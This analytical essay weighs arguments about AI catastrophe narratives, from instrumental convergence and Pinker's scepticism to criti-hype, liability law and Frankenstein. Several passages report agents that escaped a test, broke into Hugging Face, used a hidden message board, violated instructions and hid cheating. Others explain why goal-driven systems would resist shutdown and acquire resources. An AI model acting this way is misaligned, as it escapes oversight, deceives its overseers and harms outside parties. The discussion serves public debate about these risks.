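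The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. He called the fear that an artificial being must turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex", and he was tired of reading the same plot about robots. He thought of robots as industrial products and assumed that their makers would build in safeguards, just as manufacturers put handles on knives and insulation on wires. He therefore gave his fictional robots three built-in laws, which required them to keep people from harm, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority.

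People who worry about AI can accept nearly all of this. They answer that a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this argument in 2008, and it is now called instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the journalist Drew Clark lists what almost any capable system with a goal would have reason to do: stay switched on, protect the goal from alteration, acquire resources and improve its own abilities. Russell's point about the off switch is one example.

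The argument covers so many goals because a system can reach more end states by staying on. Suppose a system can reach ten end states. In one, its owner has switched it off, and it can reach the other nine only by staying on. If its goal assigns each end state a random value, being switched off will be best one time in ten, so nine goals out of ten give the system a reason to stay on. With a hundred end states, the figure is 99 out of a hundred. Most goals also give the system a reason to gain resources, since more money or computing power lets it reach more end states.

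Asimov's own story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) illustrates this well. In it, great Machines manage the world economy under a law against harming humanity. They conclude that their own destruction would do humanity the most harm, so they make protecting themselves their first concern and quietly cause their opponents to lose their jobs. They do this because of the law, not because they have an alpha-male temperament.

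The counting argument depends on several assumptions, however. It treats goals as if they were picked at random, whereas companies choose how to train their systems and can reward a system for letting people switch it off. How well that works depends on the training methods and can't be determined by counting. The argument also assumes that a system chooses actions by their effects on the world over time. Chess programs have played better than any human for about two decades without trying to stay switched on, because they compare only chess moves. Finally, the argument assumes that resources are worth the effort of getting them. A system whose goal requires only one bucket of water has little use for a second well, and one that predicts its owner would catch it stealing may do better by asking, though this restrains it only while the owner can still catch it.

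Andrew Brown, in *Screaming in a windowless van*, reports an argument that today's AI does not fit these assumptions. The well-known machine that turns everything into paper clips belongs to an older kind of AI, which learned by maximising a reward. That method produced superb players of Go and simple video games, but the world is too large and varied for it. The contrast is less clear now that companies also use rewards to train language models on long computer tasks, which brings the models closer to the systems Omohundro had in mind.

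Both sides can cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmental doom-saying, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It also says that they communicated in secret, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. As Pinker would expect, none of these actions requires a lust for domination, but the agents broke into Hugging Face without one.

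Pinker returned to the subject in September 2026 with an open letter to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a debate. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he still thinks that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, though he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, disputes the claim that intelligence is not a single quantity. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He also cites a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than people, since size has many dimensions and every object is big in some and small in others, even though a cruise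 ship is bigger than a person.

Alexander makes the stronger case in this exchange, but it concerns how capable AI may become. A very capable system could still have no drive for power, or have the drive but lack the power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that physicists do not run the world, and that a president is powerful because millions of people accept the authority of his government. Patel doesn't deny that AI could seek power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he finds more plausible than a single machine outthinking the human race. One reader replied that this should reassure nobody, since an AI that can copy itself is already a group.

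### Vivid disasters and dull safeguards

Pinker says people keep telling these tales, even if they are poor guides, because disasters are "cheap to play out in the probability-free zone of our imaginations" and can always find a worried or fascinated audience. Psychologists have evidence for something like this. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated how many Americans died from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones, such as diabetes.

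Safeguards make duller stories than runaway machines do, and tales about such machines seldom include anyone who inspects, tests or rejects them. Pinker says that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed designs and rules. He makes a similar argument about surveillance. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, since he could see no use for it except government spying. Pinker thinks that freedom of thought has depended almost entirely on laws and customs rather than technology. Inquisitors were able to suppress it with only quills and inkwells.

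Set out in steps, the inference is this:

1. Disaster stories spread because they are vivid, whether or not the disasters are likely.
2. The popularity of stories about AI destroying its makers is therefore no evidence that it will.
3. These stories leave out the testing, laws and habits that made earlier technologies safer.
4. People will tame AI in the same ways.
5. An AI disaster is therefore much less likely than the stories suggest.

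The first two steps are reasonable, but they only remove a piece of evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will escape its makers, and that the story would have become equally popular whether or not the danger was real. Learning how popular the story is should not change their estimate. To lower it, they would have to believe that such stories spread *less* when the danger is real, which would be odd.

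Jerry Kaplan, who lectures at Stanford and has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, dismisses the risk of extinction by AI too quickly. In September 2026 he told the political writer Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that it is a "made-up risk" which exists mainly because of science fiction and the film industry. He ranked it with the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. Films may well explain why most people have heard of the idea. But Wiener got his version from a checkers program, and his argument would be just as good or bad if there were no films about robots.

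In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, gives a fuller account of how such ideas spread. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, usually with sound logic. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two. These scenarios rest on looser assumptions, which careful intellectuals label as assumptions, but activists, journalists and novelists repeat the scenarios without the labels. The public loses interest if the apocalypse hasn't arrived after twenty or thirty years. According to Landau-Taylor, the error is to conclude that a disaster will happen soon because it is possible in principle.

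He finds the same leap in predictions about AI. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the world assumed a path she admitted was "relatively unrealistic", because that path was simpler to analyse. The scenario *AI 2027* later had to add a note that the date was unknown and that 2027 had only been the single most likely year.

Landau-Taylor and Pinker disagree about how old the fear is. Pinker traces tech prophecy to the Romantics and perhaps as far back as Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. Landau-Taylor finds no popular dread that technology would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution, or when trains and electric light arrived. He dates that dread to the years just after the First World War. If he is right, the fear is only about a century old, and it was a fairly reasonable response to seeing what machine guns could do.

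Landau-Taylor accepts in Palladium that technology's destructive power keeps growing and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. He has to accept the second point because how a warning spreads does not show whether it is true. A true warning would also lose its caveats as it passed from specialists to journalists. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) similarly objects to Pinker that many mistaken past predictions do not justify dismissing every later one.

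Others who hold this view today criticise the forecasts more than the storytelling. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each rests on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate climate change. They could not rule it out, but they found that every route required human action. A *New York Times* essay from the same month, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays in Romanian, describes the apocalyptic style as drawing a rising line and calling it the possible destiny of humanity. These are good reasons to distrust a precise probability of either doom or safety, since both require assumptions about the same untested events.

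The argument depends mostly on step 4, which is also the step that evidence could do most to settle. The safety record that Pinker describes is real, but people achieved it by counting accidents, which requires accidents small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. The failures of AI agents so far have been of that kind. Relying on step 4 means believing that small failures will keep coming before any very large one, and that companies will act on the small ones.

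Step 4 would be better supported if serious failures became rarer per hour of AI agent use, and if each kind of failure stopped recurring once companies knew about it. It would also be better supported if somebody outside the companies could hold back a product that failed its tests. Failures that recur after a company announces a repair would count against step 4, as would releases that go ahead over the testers' objections.

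Pinker himself has supplied some evidence against his earlier argument. In his letter to Alexander, according to IT之家, he admits that he did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. This is sensible advice, but in 2019 he argued that the prophets were ignoring a culture of safety that advanced societies already had. If that culture could be relied on, he would not need to recommend it.

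### Prometheus as a benefactor

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, treats the Prometheus myth as a nightmare that people should shake off. He complains that it haunts them "in various updated forms like Frankenstein, Oppenheimer, and Terminator", and believes that human beings will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology". He counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths it could have prevented. The manifesto consists mostly of declarations that begin "We believe", and none of them addresses what an AI system does when it goes wrong.

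Virginia Postrel, who writes about commerce and technology, is one of the "patron saints" Andreessen names at the end of his manifesto. She was appalled to hear him repeat his point about Prometheus on a podcast. In PRINT's *The Myth of Prometheus is Not a Cautionary Tale*, she quotes an earlier version of it, in which Prometheus brings "the destructive power of fire" and the Greeks fear that their own technology will rise up and destroy them. She answers "No" four times. She reads Prometheus as a wise benefactor and the source of all human culture, who knows he will probably suffer for helping humanity and does it anyway out of love. She argues that his punishment shows that Zeus is a tyrant, not that fire is dangerous.

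Postrel and Andreessen both want people to welcome new technology, but they disagree about the Greek myth. Andreessen accepts the frightening version as genuine and asks people to outgrow it. Postrel thinks that people should go back to the original, and that even Andreessen, a self-described techno-optimist, has absorbed the hostility he is fighting. His mistake is easy to understand, since Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus".

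*Prometheus Bound* supports Postrel's reading on most points, including the tyrant, the foresight and the long list of useful arts. The Athenians also held a torch race in Prometheus's honour. Some lines in the play fit her theme of gratitude less well. Prometheus says he stopped mortals from foreseeing their doom by planting blind hopes in them, and he concedes that craft is far weaker than necessity. The play probably had a sequel, *Prometheus Unbound*, which survives only in fragments. Many scholars think Zeus and Prometheus made peace in it, but nobody knows how much of a tyrant Zeus still was by the end. Postrel hopes AI will help scholars recover the lost plays from the buried library at Herculaneum, which would test her reading.

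Hesiod's version of the myth, the oldest, is a cautionary tale by any ordinary standard, contrary to the title of Postrel's essay. His Prometheus starts the quarrel by cheating Zeus, and the episode in the *Theogony* closes with the moral that nobody can deceive Zeus or get round his will. But Hesiod is warning people not to try to outwit a god, and he does not object to fire. Neither poet warns against technology, so Postrel is right on that point and Andreessen is wrong.

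A correct reading of the poets does not make AI any safer, and the heroic Prometheus can mislead people as easily as the frightening one. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026), published in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, argues that AI has replaced climate change as the main source of apocalyptic feeling. Wakefield grants that some of the risks are real, but she objects that the movements warning about climate change and AI both want to replace the "Promethean figure of mastery and self-overcoming" with a fragile creature in need of protection, and that they close off the frontier where new things begin. The climate scientist Johan Rockström once compared humanity to a man standing at the edge of Victoria Falls. Wakefield answers that people travel from all over the world to bathe in the spray there. However, those who swim at the edge go with a guide, in the months when the river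 is low.

Plato's version of the myth allows for the guide. In his dialogue *Protagoras*, the sophist of that name tells how Prometheus gave people fire and craft, which kept them fed and housed. But whenever they gathered in cities to protect themselves from wild animals, they wronged one another and scattered again. Zeus feared that they would die out, so he sent Hermes to give all of them justice and a sense of shame. The fire is a real benefit, as Postrel says, but people could not live safely with it until they also had something like Pinker's norms and institutions.

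## The view that the tales hide the people and companies behind the machine

Norms and institutions restrain people, so applying them requires knowing whose conduct to examine. Many critics of the AI industry think Promethean framings obscure this. In a creature tale, the machine is the one that acts, so it can take the blame. The company that chose the machine's goal, gave it access to other computers and decided which safeguards to leave out then drops out of the story or appears as the victim.

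This argument spread widely in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. When CNN asked Coxon how this might happen, he pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July.

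### The monster and the doctor

Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish minister of consumer affairs, makes the most political version of the argument. In *Have we lost control over AI?*, Garzón (2026) remarks that nobody except the occasional terrorist announces that he could kill us all. He thinks AI engineers can say this only because their listeners assume that the machine has broken free of its designer, like Frankenstein's creature. If an engineer builds a model that can attack companies and switches it on without limiting the damage, Garzón holds the engineer responsible, however sophisticated the model is. In his view, a few owners have always controlled AI and most of humanity never has, so he doesn't think humanity is about to lose control of it. He wants to limit the owners' power.

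Michael Hiltzik's column in the Los Angeles Times is more about carelessness. Hiltzik says the agents were still under their handlers' control, but that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped monitoring it. His worst example comes from the start of the Iran war. He writes that the US military relied on AI to identify a target that was in fact a primary school, and that the bombing killed as many as 180 people. Someone watching for a machine that rebels would miss this case, because the software gave its users an answer and they acted on it.

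The science writer Philip Ball mainly objects to how other people describe such events. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that news reports said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", like a serial killer. The report that OpenAI commissioned described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" carrying out "workstreams". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich pointed out to him that the report had no similar language for the corporations, with their own norms and ethics. In a later essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a habit of treating technologists as geniuses for letting the industry set the terms of debate. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) similarly doubts that journalists would accept almost any other industry's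 account of itself so readily.

The Canadian critic Paris Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of escaping agents win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the harm AI companies do to the environment. Pablo Sanguinetti (2026), writing in The Conversation, attacks what Langdon Winner called "autonomous technology", the idea that machines act on society by themselves. He advises writers not to make AI the subject of a sentence when it is really a tool, and he prefers verbs such as "calculate" and "predict" to "imagine" and "create".

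The same reforms would not satisfy all of these critics. More attentive staff would answer much of Hiltzik's complaint, but Garzón would still object that the same few people owned the machine, even if it were safer. The data centres Marx writes about use just as much electricity when AI agents behave well. Everyone could adopt the grammar Sanguinetti proposes without any company changing what it does.

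His advice is also hard to follow without losing information. "AI agents broke into Hugging Face" leaves out OpenAI, but "OpenAI broke into Hugging Face" suggests that someone there planned it, which is a much more serious charge. "OpenAI ran agents that broke into Hugging Face" is better than either.

Notes from the Circus' *Depth, Not Kind* goes further and argues that every verb in the story could be replaced with one that implies no agency, without changing anything else. Yet the essay's own summary, a few lines earlier, has the models "decide" that Hugging Face held something useful. The verb does little harm there because the summary also lists what the staff did. Researchers noticed the agents' hidden message board in May but didn't pursue it, and in June a team that received an alert decided there was no need to stop the test. The essay is right to object to an *Economist* headline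 about agents that conspired "against their creators". The headline mentions the makers but presents them as the injured party, although the agents had also broken into another company.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Suppose a company claims that its software can read shoppers' minds. A critic who accepts the claim and calls the software a threat to free will is also telling the company's customers that it works. A critic who tested the software and found that it guessed wrong half the time would do the company far more damage.

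Vinsel has often criticized technology's critics rather than companies. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology tend to study whatever is newest and most hyped, before many people use it, and neglect the things that already hurt people.

Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, applies the word to the sellers. He argues that when people in the industry warn that their product could wipe out humanity, they are also claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

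Seymour also makes a more technical argument. When researchers say that a model has the goal of staying switched on, they are describing a regular pattern in its output, much as one might say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. In criti-hype, he says, this description becomes a cause inside the machine, which can then produce further goals such as acquiring resources. He says that a language model is only a fixed function that runs each time someone uses it, and that any goals it has are those of the people who designed it.

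The thermostat example supports Seymour's argument less than it seems to. A thermostat wired backwards will heat a house all through a hot afternoon, and we can explain this without supposing that it wants anything. The model inside an agent may well be fixed, but the agent can save notes and read them later, so a plan can outlast a single run. Seymour is right that none of this shows an inner life, but neither Wiener's bottle factory nor the argument from instrumental convergence depends on one.

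### Do the companies mean to sell?

Showing that companies warn of doom in order to sell their products requires evidence of their motives, but most of what the critics offer shows only that the warnings have not hurt business. Garzón observes that share prices in the industry have risen spectacularly during years of such announcements. But the companies were also releasing better models in those years, so we can't tell from the prices whether investors like the warnings or ignore them.

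Hiltzik discusses a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, which Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported warned of "existential risks to humanity". The prospectus also showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion in the previous year, on revenue of $4.6 billion. Hiltzik suggests that Anthropic may have included the warning out of prudence, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said similar things in public, or that it may have been "doom-bragging" or a way to distract investors from the losses. Prudence seems the most likely explanation, because American law requires a prospectus to describe the main risks to investors, and lawyers tend to include anything whose omission might lead to a lawsuit. Distraction seems less likely because the same document reports the losses.

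The strongest evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's early years. Seymour cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which describes how early investors in OpenAI such as Elon Musk constantly talked up the threat of extinction. That fear was part of the case for founding the company in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. The argument was that if conscientious people did not build the technology, worse people would. In this case, warnings about AI did help raise money to build it.

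Other facts don't fit the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls hearing the same warnings in San Francisco, London and Oxford just over a decade ago, when AI was still an abstraction to most people and there was little to sell them. He did not believe the warnings, so he has no reason to flatter the people who gave them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's dangers. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left Anthropic before his equity vested.

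People outside the companies have also expressed alarm. Ajeya Cotra was one of the independent researchers OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes her as writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". People who study AI risk gain attention and grants when the public takes it seriously, so they have an interest too, but it does not give them a reason to advertise OpenAI's models.

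OpenAI has also given up some business. It held back Astra 6.1, the model Altman discussed with *Vanity Fair*, and the Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company had paused training of its latest models. If OpenAI had only wanted to look powerful, it could have published a frightening warning and sold the model anyway. If withholding a model also counts as marketing, as a determined critic might argue, it is hard to see what the company could do that would count against the theory.

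A more modest version of the argument holds even if no one is lying. Seymour, Ball and Garzón all accept that the people giving the warnings mostly believe them. Investors give money to people who think AI will be immensely powerful, and some of those people fear it for the same reason. Their warnings advertise the product whether or not anyone intends them to.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a similar point using Bronisław Malinowski's fieldwork in Papua New Guinea. Malinowski found that the Trobriand Islanders' myths about ancestors who came out of the ground at particular spots justified present claims to the land. Schmer-Galunder thinks that stories about visionary founders likewise give those founders authority, and that people who predict doom and people who want to speed AI up both treat the arrival of human-level AI as inevitable. This explains how a sincere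 warning can serve a company, though it doesn't show that the warning is false.

### Rules that suit the sellers

Some critics think the warnings are meant for governments as much as for customers. The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026) says that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development was a bid for self-regulation. On this reading, the signatories were telling governments to stay out of the way because AI is so powerful that only experts can handle it. But the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to a pause, which is evidence against this reading.

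The conduct of particular companies gives the suspicion more support. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires much more easily than a small competitor can. *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. A company that calls for regulation but resists specific rules may well be using its warnings to choose its own rules.

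It may not succeed, because companies don't control what other people do with a warning. Ball reports that Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that people would have to be "morons" to ignore what the experts are saying. By then, Sanders and Representative Casar had introduced something few AI companies could want, an outright ban on superintelligence (*AI 185 Preference Cascade*).

Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI war machines. Ball mentions fraud, deepfakes and breach of copyright, and cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks existential claims can create a smokescreen whether or not anybody intends one. Because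 Stilgoe's claim is about how audiences respond, reading the warnings more closely will not settle it.

### AI as normal technology

Some of these critics add that AI lacks the power the tales give it. The Indian Express article describes agents as "pseudo-autonomous bits of code" and says that AI is good at specific, repetitive tasks whose results a person can judge.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may transform the economy but reject the picture of it as something like a separate species that will determine its own future. They think people can and should remain in control of it, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs.

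They expect the change to take decades because a better method has to become a useful product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Each step is slow, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electric power because they first had to change their whole layout. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

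The essay also warns against reading too much into test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but this shows little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recalling facts, which language models are unusually good at. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that Narayanan and Kapoor later found it "strange" that the release of a single model, GPT-5, changed readers' views about where AI was heading, even though it brought their essay new attention.

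Test scores have risen a great deal since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under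 the standard conditions.

Figures on what people get out of AI look closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. METR's measure suggests one reason for the gap. If a model completes a long task only half the time, somebody has to check whether each attempt succeeded.

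The claim that AI can only do routine chores is therefore out of date, but it is fair to say that businesses are slow to benefit from it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that nobody will be able to treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. He has a commercial interest in that expectation, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that even rapid progress in methods takes a long time to change how people work.

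The Hugging Face break-in is a more awkward case for them. They write that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the agents did their damage during one of OpenAI's own tests, and the damage did not depend on hospitals or law firms reorganising their work. It seems reasonable to call a test with a route to the internet a kind of deployment, but then the speed limit has to come from the companies that run the tests, and they are competing with each other.

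The argument that the tales hide AI's makers does not depend on AI being weak, and is arguably stronger without that claim. Running an agent without safeguards is worse the more the agent can do. Garzón compares AI to nuclear bombs, and a bomb's power does not excuse the government that drops it.

### A tiger and its keeper

Some writers say that the machine did something and also blame its makers, though critics often write as if people must choose between the two. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism but also reports growing alarm among researchers. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to Patel's story of secret AI "civilizations" inside OpenAI but agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". Fowler (2026),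 in *Fragments*, likens the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. A virus has no intentions and spreads without anyone's permission, and people investigate the laboratory when one escapes.

The law already works this way in other areas. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a tiger, or other animal of a dangerous species, liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. With a dog, it generally matters whether the keeper knew that the particular animal was dangerous.

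Manufacturers face a comparable rule. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit its user in the forehead, and the California Supreme Court held that a maker can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Many other American courts adopted the same rule. A new European Union directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

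These rules all allow a full account of what the tiger did, and that account, along with what the animal had done before, usually helps the victim's case. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, complains that Patel's drama distracts from the culpability of the people at OpenAI, who had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Those warning signs were things the agents had done, so a writer who leaves out the agents' behaviour keeps readers from seeing what the staff should have acted on.

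The critics' argument is stronger where a victim has to prove carelessness. The company can then answer that nobody could have foreseen what happened, and anyone who says that makers cannot foresee what AI will do supports that defence. Strict liability removes the defence because it does not depend on carelessness, but the existing rules fit the Hugging Face case badly. OpenAI was testing the models and had not sold them to Hugging Face, and the European directive compensates individuals rather than companies. The rule for a tiger's keeper fits better because he is liable without having sold anything, but a court or legislature would have to extend it from animals to software.

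Warnings of doom may also prove expensive for the companies that give them. A company whose prospectus mentions existential risks to humanity will find it harder to argue in court that it never expected its agents to cause harm.

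## The view that the makers' fault is neglect, not invention

Many writers think that anyone who makes something powerful, including AI, has to go on looking after it, and that makers usually stop too early. They don't object to the invention itself. The law takes a similar attitude to a tiger's keeper, who may keep the animal but must pay for any harm it does. These writers tend to cite *Frankenstein*, which they think most people misread as an attack on scientific ambition.

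### What Victor Frankenstein does wrong

Victor is careless well before the creature wakes. Small body parts are slow to work with, so to save time he makes it about eight feet tall, "contrary to my first intention". He looks forward to a new species that will bless him as its creator, but he says nothing about where the creature will live or who will teach it to speak. When it opens its eyes, after nearly two years of work, Victor finds it so ugly that he runs out of the room. He falls asleep and wakes to see it holding up his bed curtain and trying to speak, with one hand stretched out "seemingly to detain me". He runs again and spends the rest of the night in the courtyard.

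In the morning Victor's friend Henry Clerval happens to arrive in town. Victor tells him nothing, and when he finds the creature gone from his rooms, he claps his hands for joy. He does not search for it. After a long illness, he studies oriental languages with Clerval.

The creature strangles Victor's young brother William and plants a portrait from the body on Justine Moritz, a family servant. Victor is certain who did it, but he keeps quiet because he expects people to think him mad, and Justine is hanged for the murder. He tells a magistrate the whole story only after the creature has also killed Clerval and Victor's bride, Elizabeth.

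Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)*, a 2025 essay prompted by Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel, compares Victor to people in technology who treat deepfakes as an unfortunate side effect of a neutral tool. The essay counts design choices, training data and release decisions as part of the creation, which seems right. But it describes Victor's first instinct as "I didn't kill anyone, my creature did", and in the novel he thinks nearly the opposite. He calls himself the true murderer, "not in deed, but in effect". His remorse is sincere, but it does nothing for Justine, who needed a witness. He more closely resembles a company head who speaks movingly of his responsibility but changes nothing.

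The creature makes its case to Victor on a glacier in the Alps. It learned to speak by listening to a poor family through a crack in their wall, and it gathered firewood for them at night. When it finally showed itself, the son beat it with a stick. Later it pulled a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shot it. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it says, and it asks Victor to do his duty towards it. Victor at first refuses to listen, but then he admits that a creator has duties to his creature and agrees to make it a companion. He later tears the half-made companion to pieces, and the creature kills Clerval and Elizabeth in revenge.

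All this is good evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence that care would have worked. Nearly everything we know about the creature's early kindness comes from the creature, and Victor warns Robert Walton, the explorer who records his story, that the creature is eloquent and not to be trusted. The creature also kills William after learning that he is a Frankenstein, and exults over the body. People who blame Victor alone tend to play down this violence. As Liberties' *Monster of the Enlightenment* points out, del Toro removes the creature's murders.

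Shelley also lets Victor draw the moral that these readers reject when he tells Walton "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", though on his deathbed he adds that someone else may succeed where he failed. The novel shows that by running away Victor lost his best chance to learn what the creature was like while it was still harmless, but it doesn't settle whether he should have made it.

### Winner and the licence to forget

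The political theorist Langdon Winner applied this view to a whole society's relationship with its machines in "Frankenstein's Problem", the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He starts from the epigraph to *Frankenstein*, in which Milton's Adam complains that he never asked God to make him. He thinks the novel is really about "things that have been created but not in a context of sufficient care".

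Winner's retelling of *Frankenstein* is loose in places. He calls William's death unintentional, and he has Victor tell his troubles to a friend, when Victor hides them from Clerval. The second slip weakens Winner's case, because hiding the truth makes Victor's neglect worse.

Winner thinks people behave like Victor because of what tools are for. They work hard on a device until it does its job, and then they want to stop thinking about it. He calls technology a "license to forget". Suppose a hospital buys a program to plan its nurses' shifts, and the staff who used to plan them leave. Five years later, nobody remembers why the wards change shifts at six, and nobody dares change the time because the program might fail. The hospital now arranges its work around a program that has no aims of its own. In the previous section, Sanguinetti treated autonomous technology as an error of grammar.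 Winner is aware of that trap, but he means that people give up decisions one at a time and then can't easily take them back.

He also describes how an organisation can benefit from forgetting. Under what he calls the doctrine of "plausible deniability", officials arrange not to receive bad news so they can later say truthfully they did not know.

Winner doubts that better supervision would achieve much. He thinks that the decision to use a technology at all often matters far more than the rules for using it. He would prefer technologies that non-experts can understand at once, that people can easily alter, and that do not make their users dependent. He also proposes "epistemological Luddism", in which a group agrees to disconnect a system for a while and studies what happens. The hospital, for example, might plan its shifts by hand for a month to find out which features of the program's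 schedules anyone wanted.

The first of these principles seems too strict, since it would also count against an MRI scanner. The experiment in disconnection is more useful, and it is arguably more important for language models than for most machines, because people adopt them informally and nobody keeps a list of the tasks that depend on them.

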